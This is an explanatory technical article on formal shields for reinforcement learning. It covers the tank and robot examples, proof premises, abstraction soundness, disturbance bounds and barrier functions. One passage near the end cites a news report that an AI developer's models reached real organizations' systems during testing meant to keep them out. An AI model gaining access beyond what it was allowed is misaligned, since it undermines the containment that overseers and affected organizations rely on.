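# What formal shield guarantees assume about models, abstractions and specifications

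## What a shield is and what its correctness theorem says

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This procedure does not rule out harmful actions, either during learning or afterwards. Designers can penalize such actions, but this only discourages them. A shield is a separate component between the agent and its environment that allows only actions after which safety can still be maintained. Engineers compute it in advance from a formal specification of what must never happen and a model of how the environment can respond to actions. The computation comes with a proof that the shielded agent never violates the specification. Control engineers call a shield a "safety filter".

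The term "shield" goes back to *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which applied it to reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents, and its construction still shows most clearly what the proof needs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the guarantees as "always relative to the world model". So the proof establishes a conditional statement, and anyone who relies on it has to know the conditions, which become visible when one builds a shield by hand.

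### The agent, the tank and the specification

An agent's environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that scores each transition. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and running it in an MDP produces an infinite trace $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 a_2 \ldots$.

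Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as an example, which is small enough to check by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed, and it tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way nobody has written down, so the agent has to learn it. The designers know only roughly how the water flows, but that is enough to build a shield. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds because switching wears out the valve.

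To hand such requirements to an algorithm, one writes them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about traces. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Two of them suffice here: $\mathbf{X}$ ("next") moves a statement one step into the future, and $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") requires it at every step. The formula $\mathbf{G}(r \vee \mathbf{X}g)$, for instance, holds on a trace if at every position either $r$ is true now or $g$ is true one step later. The tank's specification is a conjunction of four parts:

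$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)$$
$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)$$
$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)$$
$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)$$

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The fourth is the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

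This is a safety specification in the technical sense, which means that every trace that violates it has a "bad prefix", a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Open, closed, open" is one such prefix. The requirement that the tank be full at some point has no bad prefix, because the tank could always still fill later. Such requirements are called liveness properties, and the theorem below does not cover them.

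For every safety formula there is a finite automaton that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state as soon as it has read a bad prefix. The tank's automaton tracks only the current valve setting and whether that setting must last for two more seconds, one more, or none, which gives six states plus the error state. For other formulas, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*.

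### From the abstraction to the winning region

The specification alone is not enough to determine when a shield should act, because by the time the automaton reaches its error state, the violation has already happened. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before there is anything abnormal to detect. To act early enough, the shield also needs information about what the environment can do next, which the environment abstraction provides.

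An abstraction begins with a labelling function $f$, which maps each real state to the facts that the shield reads. A second automaton reads the sequence of labels and actions and has its own set of accepting states. It is an abstraction of the MDP if every trace the MDP can produce keeps it in those states. The automaton may also accept traces that the MDP cannot produce, and it contains no probabilities.

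For the tank, let the label be the level in whole litres, so that the safe levels run from 1 to 99. Alshiekh and colleagues list only three labels in their text, for levels below 1, between 1 and 99, and above 99, but a shield that acts at particular levels needs finer labels. If the level is 50 and the valve is open for the next second, the abstraction accepts only 50, 51 or 52 as the next label, since the net change lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres. If the valve is closed, it accepts only 49 or 50.

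The next step combines the two automata into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. In each round the environment picks a label, the system picks an action, and both automata move. The system wins if it stays in safe states forever. A game state is safe if the specification automaton has not reached its error state or if the abstraction automaton has left its accepting states. In the second case the environment has done something that the model excludes, and the construction counts this as a win for the system, which Alechina and Logan call a "debatable choice". Alshiekh and colleagues merge all these excluded states into one "paradise" state and all error states into another, and arrive at 602 states for the tank. Six valve situations times a hundred levels would account for the other 600.

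Solving the game means finding its winning region, the set $W$ of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the modelled environment does. The algorithm starts with the set of all safe states and discards every state in which, for each available action, some environment response could lead out of the set. It repeats this on the remaining states until a pass discards nothing. The running time is linear in the size of the game.

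On the tank, the algorithm stops discarding states after two passes. The first pass discards levels of 98 and 99 litres when the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because another 2 litres would bring the level to 100 or more. It also discards a level of 1 litre when the valve must stay closed. The second pass discards 96 and 97 litres when the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and 2 litres when it must stay closed for two more seconds. The winning region and the actions that keep the system inside it are as follows.

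| Valve now | Seconds it must still hold | Winning levels (litres) | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 | stay open |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 | stay open |
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 | stay open at 97 or below; close at 4 or above |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 | stay closed |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 | stay closed |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 | stay closed at 2 or above; open at 93 or below |

The most important numbers in the table for what follows are 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield lets the valve open, and 4 litres, the lowest at which it lets the valve close. Opening the valve at level $x$ commits the tank to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case 2 litres arrive each second and none leave, so the level rises to $x + 3 \times 2$. This must not exceed 99, so $x$ can be at most 93. Closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which up to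 1 litre drains each second. The level can fall to $x - 3$, which must be at least 1, so below 4 litres the shield keeps an open valve open.

This calculation uses only the extremes of the flow rates. If the inflow is usually 1.5 litres a second and the outflow usually 0.5, opening the valve at 94 litres would normally raise the level to a safe 97, but the shield still forbids it. The thresholds also don't predict what the level will do. With inflow and outflow both at 1 litre a second, it could stay at 2 litres indefinitely with the valve open and still satisfy the specification. Alechina and Logan restate the example with a net rise of 1 to 2 litres a second whenever the valve is open, which rules out a constant level but leaves the thresholds at 93 and 4.

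A winning region can also be too small to be useful. An abstraction that allowed any change of level would include all of the real tank's behaviour, but it would also let the water jump from 50 litres to 100 in a second, so no state would be winning. A shield is possible only because the abstraction bounds the flows.

### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

Once $W$ is known, the shield is a lookup. It tracks the current game state $g$, reads the label $l$, and allows exactly those actions $a$ whose successor $\delta(g,l,a)$ lies in $W$, where $\delta$ is the game's transition function. Designers can connect it to the agent in two ways.

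A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it decides, and the agent picks one. At 95 litres, with the valve closed and free to move, the list contains only "stay closed". Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, implement this in their Python library TempestPy as a mask, a row of yes-or-no values that the learning algorithm receives at each step. This implementation requires an algorithm that accepts masks.

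A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen. If the action is safe, the shield lets it through; if not, the shield executes a safe one in its place. This works with any agent, including one already trained without a shield. When the shield replaces an action during training, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

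The proof is essentially the same for both. In either arrangement, what reaches the environment is an action that leads back into $W$.

### The theorem, its proof and where the premises enter

Suppose that the game's initial state lies in the winning region. (Otherwise there is no shield to build. A tank that starts at 99 litres with the valve just opened is beyond help.) Then the theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues comes to this:

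> Suppose the abstraction covers an MDP and its labelling function $f$. Then, for any learner and any trace $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ that the MDP, the learner and the shield can produce together, the labelled trace $(f(s_0),a_0)(f(s_1),a_1)\ldots$ satisfies the specification. The shield also allows at least one action at every step.

Most of the theorem's content is in the order of its quantifiers. "Every learner" includes an untrained network, a badly trained one, and an adversary trying to flood the building, so nobody has to inspect the agent. "Every trace" includes unlucky runs, however improbable. But the guarantee covers only the environments that the abstraction allows.

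The proof takes five steps.

1. At each step the shield reads $f(s_i)$, and the environment executes an action $a_i$ that the shield has allowed. Both automata move on this pair, so the game state in the shield's memory is the true state of both automata on the real trace. The premise about labels and timing enters here.
2. The game starts in $W$. From any state in $W$, whatever label comes next, some action leads back into $W$; the backward computation would have discarded the state otherwise. The shield allows only such actions, so by induction the game never leaves $W$ and the shield never runs out of actions. This step is a fact about a finite graph and assumes nothing about the world.
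3. Every state in $W$ is safe in the game's sense. So at each moment either the specification automaton is clear of its error state, or the abstraction automaton has left its accepting states.
4. The real environment never drives the abstraction automaton out of its accepting states, because that is the definition of an abstraction. The premise about the abstraction enters here, and with it the bounds on disturbances. If 3 litres flow into the tank in one second, this line is false.
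5. Only the first alternative of step 3 remains. The specification automaton never reaches its error state, and the trace satisfies the formula.

When step 4 fails, the theorem is silent: the game has already counted that case as won.

Correctness alone is easy to achieve. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a correct shield as one under which every agent produces only traces that the specification permits, and notes that any single correct agent can provide such a shield if its choices overrule everyone else's. A useful shield should also interfere little. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that theirs interferes as little as possible among the shields that are correct for every MDP the abstraction covers. For any action the shield forbids, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which that action would carry a non-zero probability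 of a violation whatever the learner did later. In the tank example, this MDP is a tank whose inflow happens to run at 2 litres a second while its outflow stops. The shield is therefore as permissive as it can be *given the abstraction*, and a looser abstraction produces a stricter shield.

Experiments add little to the theorem. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in under a second and trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. The agents found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but found it significantly sooner with it. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The faster learning is a real finding, but the absence of violations is what the theorem predicts when the abstraction fits. The abstractions were likely to fit here because the researchers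 generated the simulated tank for the example themselves and describe the abstractions in their grid-world experiments as precise. Such runs test the code but provide very little evidence about whether step 4 would hold for a real tank.

The guarantee therefore rests on the following premises.

1. The abstraction accepts every behaviour that the real environment can show. For the tank, this means that water enters only through the valve and leaves only through the outlet, that a closed valve lets nothing in, and that the model's starting state matches the real one. A leak, or a second inlet that nobody drew on the plan, would break it.
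2. Disturbances stay within their bounds: inflow between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, outflow at most 1. Logically this is part of the first premise, since a bound is one more thing that the abstraction asserts. It deserves its own place because it fails differently. The model has the right parts and one of its numbers is wrong.
3. The transition probabilities are correct, if the shield uses any. The theorem above does not, because it only asks which transitions are possible. A probabilistic shield, which keeps the probability of a violation below a threshold instead of excluding violations, depends on the numbers themselves. According to Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, existing techniques typically assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which they seldom are in practice.
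4. The labels are true and on time, and the environment executes the action that the shield let through. The theorem concerns $f(s_i)$, the label of the state the tank is really in, whereas a deployed shield gets a reading from a gauge. In TempestPy the user has to write the function that translates observations into states of the model, and the proof takes that function as given. Timing belongs here as well: "three steps" means three seconds only if a step lasts a second.
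5. The specification expresses what its authors wanted. No line of the proof uses this premise. It comes in afterwards, when someone reads "the labelled trace satisfies the formula" as "the tank is safe". The four conjuncts above do not mention temperature, so a shield that satisfies them perfectly would let the agent boil the water.

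## The environment abstraction must contain everything that can happen

The proof for the hot-water tank depends on one step about the world: the real tank never produces a sequence of levels and valve settings that the abstraction excludes. An abstraction with this property is sound. To put it exactly, let $\mathrm{Tr}_f(\mathcal{M})$ be the set of labelled traces $(f(s_0),a_0)(f(s_1),a_1)\ldots$ that the real MDP $\mathcal{M}$ can produce under any choice of actions. Let $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{A})$ be the set of traces that keep the abstraction automaton $\mathcal{A}$ in its accepting states. Then $\mathcal{A}$ is sound if

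$$\mathrm{Tr}_f(\mathcal{M}) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{A}).$$

Alshiekh and colleagues call such an abstraction "conservative", and their list of assumptions simply includes that somebody has constructed one.

The definition covers everything the environment can do, however rarely it does it. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) distinguish transitions that the structure of the environment rules out from those that have probability zero, and they count the latter as possible. Their model for checking safety must contain exactly the same transitions as the real MDP. The safety theorem requires only that no real transition is missing. Excluding transitions that the real MDP lacks keeps the shield from being stricter than necessary.

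Surplus behaviour in the abstraction does not harm safety and only makes the shield stricter. Suppose a second abstraction $\mathcal{A}'$ allows everything that $\mathcal{A}$ allows and more. A strategy that stays safe against every response in $\mathcal{A}'$ also stays safe against every response in $\mathcal{A}$, because $\mathcal{A}'$ includes all of those responses.

### A five-state example

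Consider a delivery robot that must never end up in the river.

| State | Action | What can really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | wait | stays at the depot |
| Depot | drive | reaches the bridge |
| Bridge | turn back | returns to the depot |
| Bridge | cross | reaches the shop; once in 1,000 crossings, skids |
| Skid | brake or steer | falls into the river |
| Shop | return | takes a tunnel back to the depot |
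| River | none | stays in the river |

A sound abstraction lists both outcomes of crossing. The backward computation starts from the four states other than the river and discards the skid, because both braking and steering lead from there into the river. The next pass discards nothing, so the winning region consists of the depot, the bridge and the shop. Crossing might lead out of this region, so the shield forbids it, which keeps the robot out of the river but also prevents it from delivering anything.

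If the abstraction omits the transition from the bridge to the skid, the winning region stays the same and every proof step about the finite graph is still correct, but the shield now allows crossing. An agent that earns a reward for each delivery will cross as often as it can, and over 1,000 crossings the chance of at least one skid is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent.

If the abstraction includes transitions that cannot happen, the error tends to show up early, as poor performance or a failed computation. If the designers wrongly believe that driving from the depot might cause a skid, the shield keeps the robot at the depot. If they also wrongly believe that waiting might cause one, the depot drops out of the winning region and there is no shield to deploy. A missing transition makes the shield look better, because the robot makes deliveries, and nothing seems wrong until it skids.

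Some omissions do not put the robot in the river. If the tunnel sometimes brings the robot out at the bridge and the model leaves this out, the robot is still in a winning state, but the theorem no longer applies. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won once the abstraction is contradicted, so from then on the shield would allow every action, including the crossing.

### Models written by hand and models generated from simulators

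People who knew roughly how water flows wrote the tank's abstraction. Writing an abstraction takes judgement about what to leave out, because a model that keeps every detail is too large to solve. Pranger and Könighofer say the usual step is to keep only the state features that matter for the specification, and that this can take considerable effort and expertise in modelling languages.

A shield can lose soundness when its abstraction omits a variable that seems irrelevant to safety. The tank's designers left out water temperature, but water expands by about 3.5 per cent between 10 and 90 °C, so 97 litres of cold water take up more than 100 litres when hot. The abstraction assumes that the level never rises while the valve is closed. A full tank heated with the valve closed and no outflow could therefore overflow even though the shield approved every action.

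Generating the model with a program removes some of these errors. Pranger and Könighofer do this for MiniGridSafe, their extension of a library of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. One function call turns the definition of a grid world into a model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. The model is readable, but the user "is not required to write or inspect this model". Because the environment and model are, in their words, "aligned by construction", the user also doesn't have to supply a function that translates observations into model states.

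If the translator is correct, the shield is proven sound, but only for the simulator. In one of their examples, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a fixed probability of 0.1 of slipping north or south. If someone used such a grid to plan a real robot's movements, and the robot could slide two tiles where the definition allows only one, the generated model would lack that transition. Training and testing would not reveal the gap, because both would run on the definition that the model came from. This is not a defect in a study that stays within the grid, but it matters more for physical machines. Planned future work includes similar translations for the robotics library Isaac Lab.

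The workflow can produce a model that allows more behavior than the environment has. In another example, a second figure patrols a fixed route, but the generated model treats it as an adversary that can choose any move the grid's rules allow. The shield should therefore still work if the route changes, as long as the figure follows those rules.

Jin and colleagues report that their method copes with shifts between simulation and reality without further training. The method uses a learned model to pick a rewarding action among the safe ones, so errors in that model reduce reward. Even under such shifts, its safety depends on a separate transition model and a fallback controller, both of which they assume to be given and correct.

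### Cutting continuous motion into cells

Physical systems have infinitely many states, so the game needs a finite version of them. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, study systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. They cut the state space into equal cells. Write $R_a(s)$ for the set of states that the system may be in at the controller's next decision after it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The game has a transition from cell $C$ to cell $D$ under action $a$ exactly when

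$$D \cap \bigcup_{s \in C} R_a(s) \neq \varnothing.$$

The abstraction includes a transition from one cell to another if any point in the first can reach any point in the second. A cell counts as safe only if all of it lies in the safe set. Under these definitions, a strategy that is safe in the game between cells is provably safe in the continuous system. Safety here applies only at the moments when the controller acts, so briefly leaving the safe set between those moments does not count as a violation.

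The union in this formula runs over every point of the cell, and leaving points out can make the shield unsafe. Suppose that the tank's inflow were at most 1.5 litres a second and its label were the level rounded down. If we compute only from the bottom of each cell, 50 litres can become at most 51.5, so the abstraction lets the label rise only from 50 to 51. But the label 50 also covers 50.9 litres, which can become 52.4. Without the transition from 50 to 52, three seconds of inflow appear to raise the label by at most 3, so the shield lets the valve open at 96 litres. The real level could then reach 100.5 litres or more. The sound version lets the label rise by up to 2 each second and forbids opening the valve above a label of 93. This is slightly too strict, since opening at 94 would also be safe. Smaller cells reduce this excess strictness, but there are more of them to compute.

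Computing the relation exactly is often impossible because it requires knowing every state that the system can reach from a cell within one control period. For non-linear dynamics with, for example, trigonometric functions, this problem is undecidable. Brorholt and colleagues compare two alternatives to exact computation, using the example of a bouncing ball that must never come to rest. Every tenth of a second, the controller decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit works only when the ball is at a height of 4 metres or more. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce.

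One way to do this is to over-approximate. The tool JuliaReach computes a region guaranteed to contain all reachable states, and every cell the region touches counts as a possible successor. The resulting shield is safe by construction. Computing it for 3.6 million cells took 41 hours, although the state consists only of height and velocity and the ball's motion between bounces is linear. Doubling the time step still left the computation at more than 24 hours, and the region was so loose that it made the starting state appear unsafe.

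The other way is to sample. The researchers place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate one control period from each, and record the cells where the runs end. With four points per dimension, this took 19 minutes. Simulating only a typical outcome of a chance event, such as a bounce, would miss the worst one, so they treat the random quantity as another dimension to sample, or use its worst value where they know it.

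Every transition found in this way is real, but others may be missing, so the relation is an under-approximation and the safety theorem no longer applies. Brorholt and colleagues say so plainly and test the shields instead. They let an agent act at random under each shield for a million episodes, since a trained agent might rarely put the shield to the test. On a grid twice as coarse in each dimension, with two points per dimension, they found an unsafe run. With four or more they found none, and they report a safety probability of at least 99.9999 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. (A million clean episodes by themselves support about 99.9995 per cent, the figure they give for their other systems.)

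Brorholt and colleagues' results for a voltage converter show that a shield can pass a test even when its abstraction is incomplete. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed without a violation. With three points on the same grid, the starting state was classified as unsafe and no shield existed. Since sampled transitions are always real, the extra points must have exposed some that the first computation missed, so the first shield existed only because its abstraction was incomplete. They suggest that such shields do well in tests because a relation between whole cells often tolerates small errors. That seems plausible, because an omitted successor matters only if it is a losing cell and the sampling found no other losing successor. But this tolerance doesn't make the abstraction complete, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

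### Automata learned from runs

When there is no model or simulator to examine, the abstraction can come from the agent's own experience. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton while the agent trains and rebuild the shield from it at regular intervals. Their method extends RPNI, an algorithm for inferring automata from examples. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree whose nodes each represent one history of actions by the agent and the environment. It then merges nodes whose recorded futures do not conflict, so if an action led to a crash after one history, the shield also treats that action as unsafe after similar histories.

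When data are scarce, the algorithm can merge nodes that should stay separate. In Waga and colleagues' version of the tank, the automaton's input records only whether the level is low, safe or high. A history that ends at 60 litres therefore can't be distinguished from one that ends at 97 until one of them has led to an overflow. The original algorithm merges any two nodes unless there is a counterexample. Waga and colleagues require positive evidence that the nodes match, in the form of a sufficiently long sequence they share.

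They also had to decide how the shield should treat actions that nobody has tried. The standard construction would block them, and the agent could hardly explore. So they send every undefined transition to an extra state that counts as safe. This makes training possible, but it reverses the rule for a sound abstraction, which must allow for every outcome that nobody has ruled out.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if every sequence of actions that the real system can carry out is also possible in the learned automaton and yields the same output. RPNI is certain to learn such an automaton once the data include a characteristic set of sequences. That set depends on the true system, so someone who doesn't know the system cannot check whether the data include it.

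The shield also limits the data, because the agent never tries a blocked action and so never records what would have followed. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lack a characteristic set even in the limit. Their weaker claim is that if the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows, in long enough episodes, the data will describe the part of the system that the shield leaves open, and the shield will then block everything unsafe. This is safety in the limit, and it doesn't establish when a particular training run becomes safe.

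While the learned automaton is still inaccurate, the shield blocks any harmless action that the automaton wrongly treats as dangerous, so the agent cannot discover the mistake by trying the action. If the automaton wrongly treats a dangerous action as harmless, the agent may try it and cause a violation. The method then uses the violation to correct the automaton, which means it learns about danger partly through accidents.

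In experiments averaged over 30 runs, the dynamic shield produced the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven benchmarks. In a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77 per cent compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, they fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controllers were safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent without the shield. Fewer accidents during training are a gain for a system that nobody can model, but they fall far short of the theorem's guarantee for a sound abstraction. The method also assumes that the agent's and the environment's actions together determine the outcome. The benchmarks favoured it in this respect, because the researchers removed any randomness that the shield could not observe.

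### What the Markov assumption hides

All these methods assume that the environment is an MDP over the chosen states. The tank's proof uses no probabilities, so it may not need this assumption. In the game, the environment may choose its responses by any rule, including one that depends on the whole past. Even an adversary who controlled the inflow and remembered every move of the valve could not make the tank overflow, as long as the inflow stayed within the modelled limits.

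Memory in the environment causes trouble when it adds a response the model doesn't list. Suppose half a litre of water stands in the pipe behind the valve and runs into the tank after the valve closes. The shield correctly closes the valve at 99.6 litres, but the tank still overflows. What happens after the valve closes now depends on how long ago it was open, which the abstraction ignores. An automaton can track this, so the designers could add a state for a valve that has only just closed, but they would first have to know about the water in the pipe.

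Drift can also make the abstraction incomplete over time. The specification must always hold, so the abstraction has to remain valid for as long as the shield is in service. A seal that wears out in the third year introduces a transition that measurements from the first week could not have shown. Jin and colleagues' claim that the agent's choices become optimal requires a static environment, because the safety check does not account for future changes. A shield with estimated probabilities depends even more on stability, because its estimates rely on past samples being representative of future ones.

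Finally, an MDP has one agent, so the environment's transitions must include everything else that acts, such as a plumber who opens a bypass. The boundary of the system is also an assumption that somebody has to check. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* reports that an AI developer's models reached the real systems of three organizations from tests meant to keep them away from such systems. The developer, which disclosed the case in July 2026, attributed it to what it called a misunderstanding with its testing partner. The case involved no formal shield.

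Designers who doubt their model can use several. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) observe that earlier formal methods, including shielding, offer no guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. Their procedure starts with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, and permits only actions that are safe under all of them. It drops a candidate when an observed transition contradicts it, and can allow more actions as the set shrinks. At every step, at least one action must be safe under all the remaining candidates, which limits how much they can differ.

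This requires only that the set contain a correct model, not that a single chosen model be correct. For the tank, the set might contain one model with a tight valve and one with a valve that always leaks half a litre a second. A few seconds of observation with the valve closed would eliminate the leaking one. If the valve then began to leak in the third year, the remaining model would also be wrong, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

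## Bounds on disturbances and on other agents' behaviour

The shield for the hot-water tank lets the valve open at 93 litres on the assumption that at most 2 litres flow in during each of the next three seconds. If the pressure in the supply pipe rises so that 2.5 litres flow in each second, and nobody is drawing hot water, the level goes from 93 litres to 95.5, 98 and then 100.5, and the tank overflows. After two seconds, the agent can only close the valve early, which breaks the three-second rule, or let the tank overflow.

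The same pipe does no harm while at least half a litre flows out each second, because the level then rises by no more than 2 litres a second and the abstraction tracks only the level. The tank could therefore run for months before the wrong number causes a flood.

The limit of 2 litres a second is a disturbance bound, the largest deviation from normal behaviour that the proof allows for. The disturbance might be wind for a drone, or the braking of the vehicle in front for a car. In the tank's game, the bound is implicit in the list of transitions. Shields for continuous systems state the bound as an explicit set, which makes it easier to see what depends on it.

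### Shields for continuous motion

Control engineers describe a continuous system by an equation $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$, where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ the control input and $d$ the disturbance. The designers choose a set $D$ and assume that $d$ always stays within it.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the winning region of such a system as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, start from a function $l(x)$ that is negative in the states to avoid, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. The value of a state is the smallest margin that occurs over the whole run if both sides play as well as they can:

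$$V(x) = \min_{\xi}\,\max_{u}\,\min_{s}\; l(x(s)).$$

Here $s$ is time, and $\xi$ is the disturbance's strategy, which can react to the control input but cannot use its future values. The controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance in $D$ wherever $V(x) \geq 0$. Where $V(x)$ is negative, some disturbance in $D$ leads to a safety violation under every control input.

Most numerical methods for computing $V$ become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Researchers therefore train neural networks to play both sides of the game, as in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026). *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) plays the game inside a learned model of the environment, with a disturbance set calibrated from data. If the trained adversary never finds the worst disturbance, the computed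 region can be too large, and the theorem about the exact $V$ doesn't apply to that region.

A control barrier function avoids solving the whole game. It is a function $B(x)$ that is non-negative on a chosen safe set and negative in every state to avoid. The set stays safe if the controller can always satisfy the robust barrier condition:

$$\max_{u \in U}\,\min_{d \in D}\; \nabla B(x)\cdot f(x,u,d) \;\geq\; -\alpha(B(x)).$$

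The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes, since $\nabla B$ is the gradient of $B$. $U$ is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Often $\alpha(B)$ is a constant times $B$. The condition lets $B$ fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. Because of the minimum over $d$, the chosen input must satisfy the condition for every $d$ in the disturbance set.

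If the disturbance simply adds to the motion, so that $\dot{x} = f_0(x) + g(x)u + d$, and its size is at most $\bar{d}$, the worst case points straight against the gradient. The condition becomes

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f_0(x) + g(x)u\big) - \|\nabla B(x)\|\,\bar{d} \;\geq\; -\alpha(B(x)).$$

*Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) accounts for disturbances by subtracting one term from its barrier condition, which makes the condition stricter. It assumes only a known upper bound on the disturbance, which may vary with place and time. It uses another such bound for the difference between the input that the filter outputs and the one that the motors deliver.

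For example, a tank without the three-second rule might have a pump that can add or remove water at any rate $u$, while up to 0.5 litres a second seep in from elsewhere. With $B = 100 - x$ and $\alpha(B) = 0.5B$, the condition is $u \leq 0.5(100 - x) - 0.5$. At 93 litres the agent may add up to 3 litres a second. At 99 litres it may add nothing, and above that it has to pump water out. If the agent chooses too high a rate, the filter substitutes the closest rate that meets the condition.

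Choi and colleagues point out that there is no general method for finding a barrier function, and that the barrier condition may have no solution when actuators are limited. The robust version also needs the worst disturbance, which is generally intractable to compute according to *Safety on the Fly* (2024). That paper's method samples disturbance trajectories instead, so it can miss the worst one, much as sampled transitions can miss a successor cell.

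Model predictive shielding checks each action as it comes up instead of computing the region. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, call a state recoverable if the agent can take its next action and a backup controller can then bring the system into an invariant set within a fixed number of steps, without a violation on the way. An invariant set is one that the system never leaves under the backup controller. If the check fails, the backup controller takes over at once. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a similar method for a mobile robot, with backup manoeuvres that end in a full stop.

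This method uses the disturbance bound both to predict the recovery and to support the claim that the invariant set is invariant. Goodall and Belardinelli learn the system's dynamics from data, but they still assume that the range of the disturbances is bounded and known, and that someone supplies the backup controller and its invariant set. According to them, the original model predictive shielding required a known, deterministic environment, and a later robust version relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

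### A robot and an obstacle that moves too fast

Other agents are also disturbances, so a proof must assume a bound on their behaviour. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allows obstacles to move in any direction and change direction at will, as long as their speed never exceeds $V$. It proves a property it calls passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving. The property still holds if an obstacle hits the robot after the robot has stopped.

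The robot may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + V\frac{v}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(v+V)\right).$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two control decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far the obstacle can travel in the $v/b$ seconds that braking takes. The last term allows for the robot accelerating for up to $\varepsilon$ seconds before it can react, and then having to brake to lose the speed it has gained, while the obstacle keeps approaching.

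Once the robot is braking, only the first two terms matter, and the proof shows that the distance always exceeds their sum while the robot moves. With $v = 2$ m/s, $b = 2$ m/s² and $V = 1.5$ m/s, the sum is $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ metres. If the obstacle actually moves at 2.5 m/s, the robot needs $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$ metres. A robot that starts to brake 2.5 metres away from such an obstacle hits it after about 0.65 seconds, while still moving at 0.7 m/s. Reaction time slightly widens the gap between the two required distances. If the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second, the full formula gives 3.03 metres for the slower obstacle and 4.18 for the faster one.

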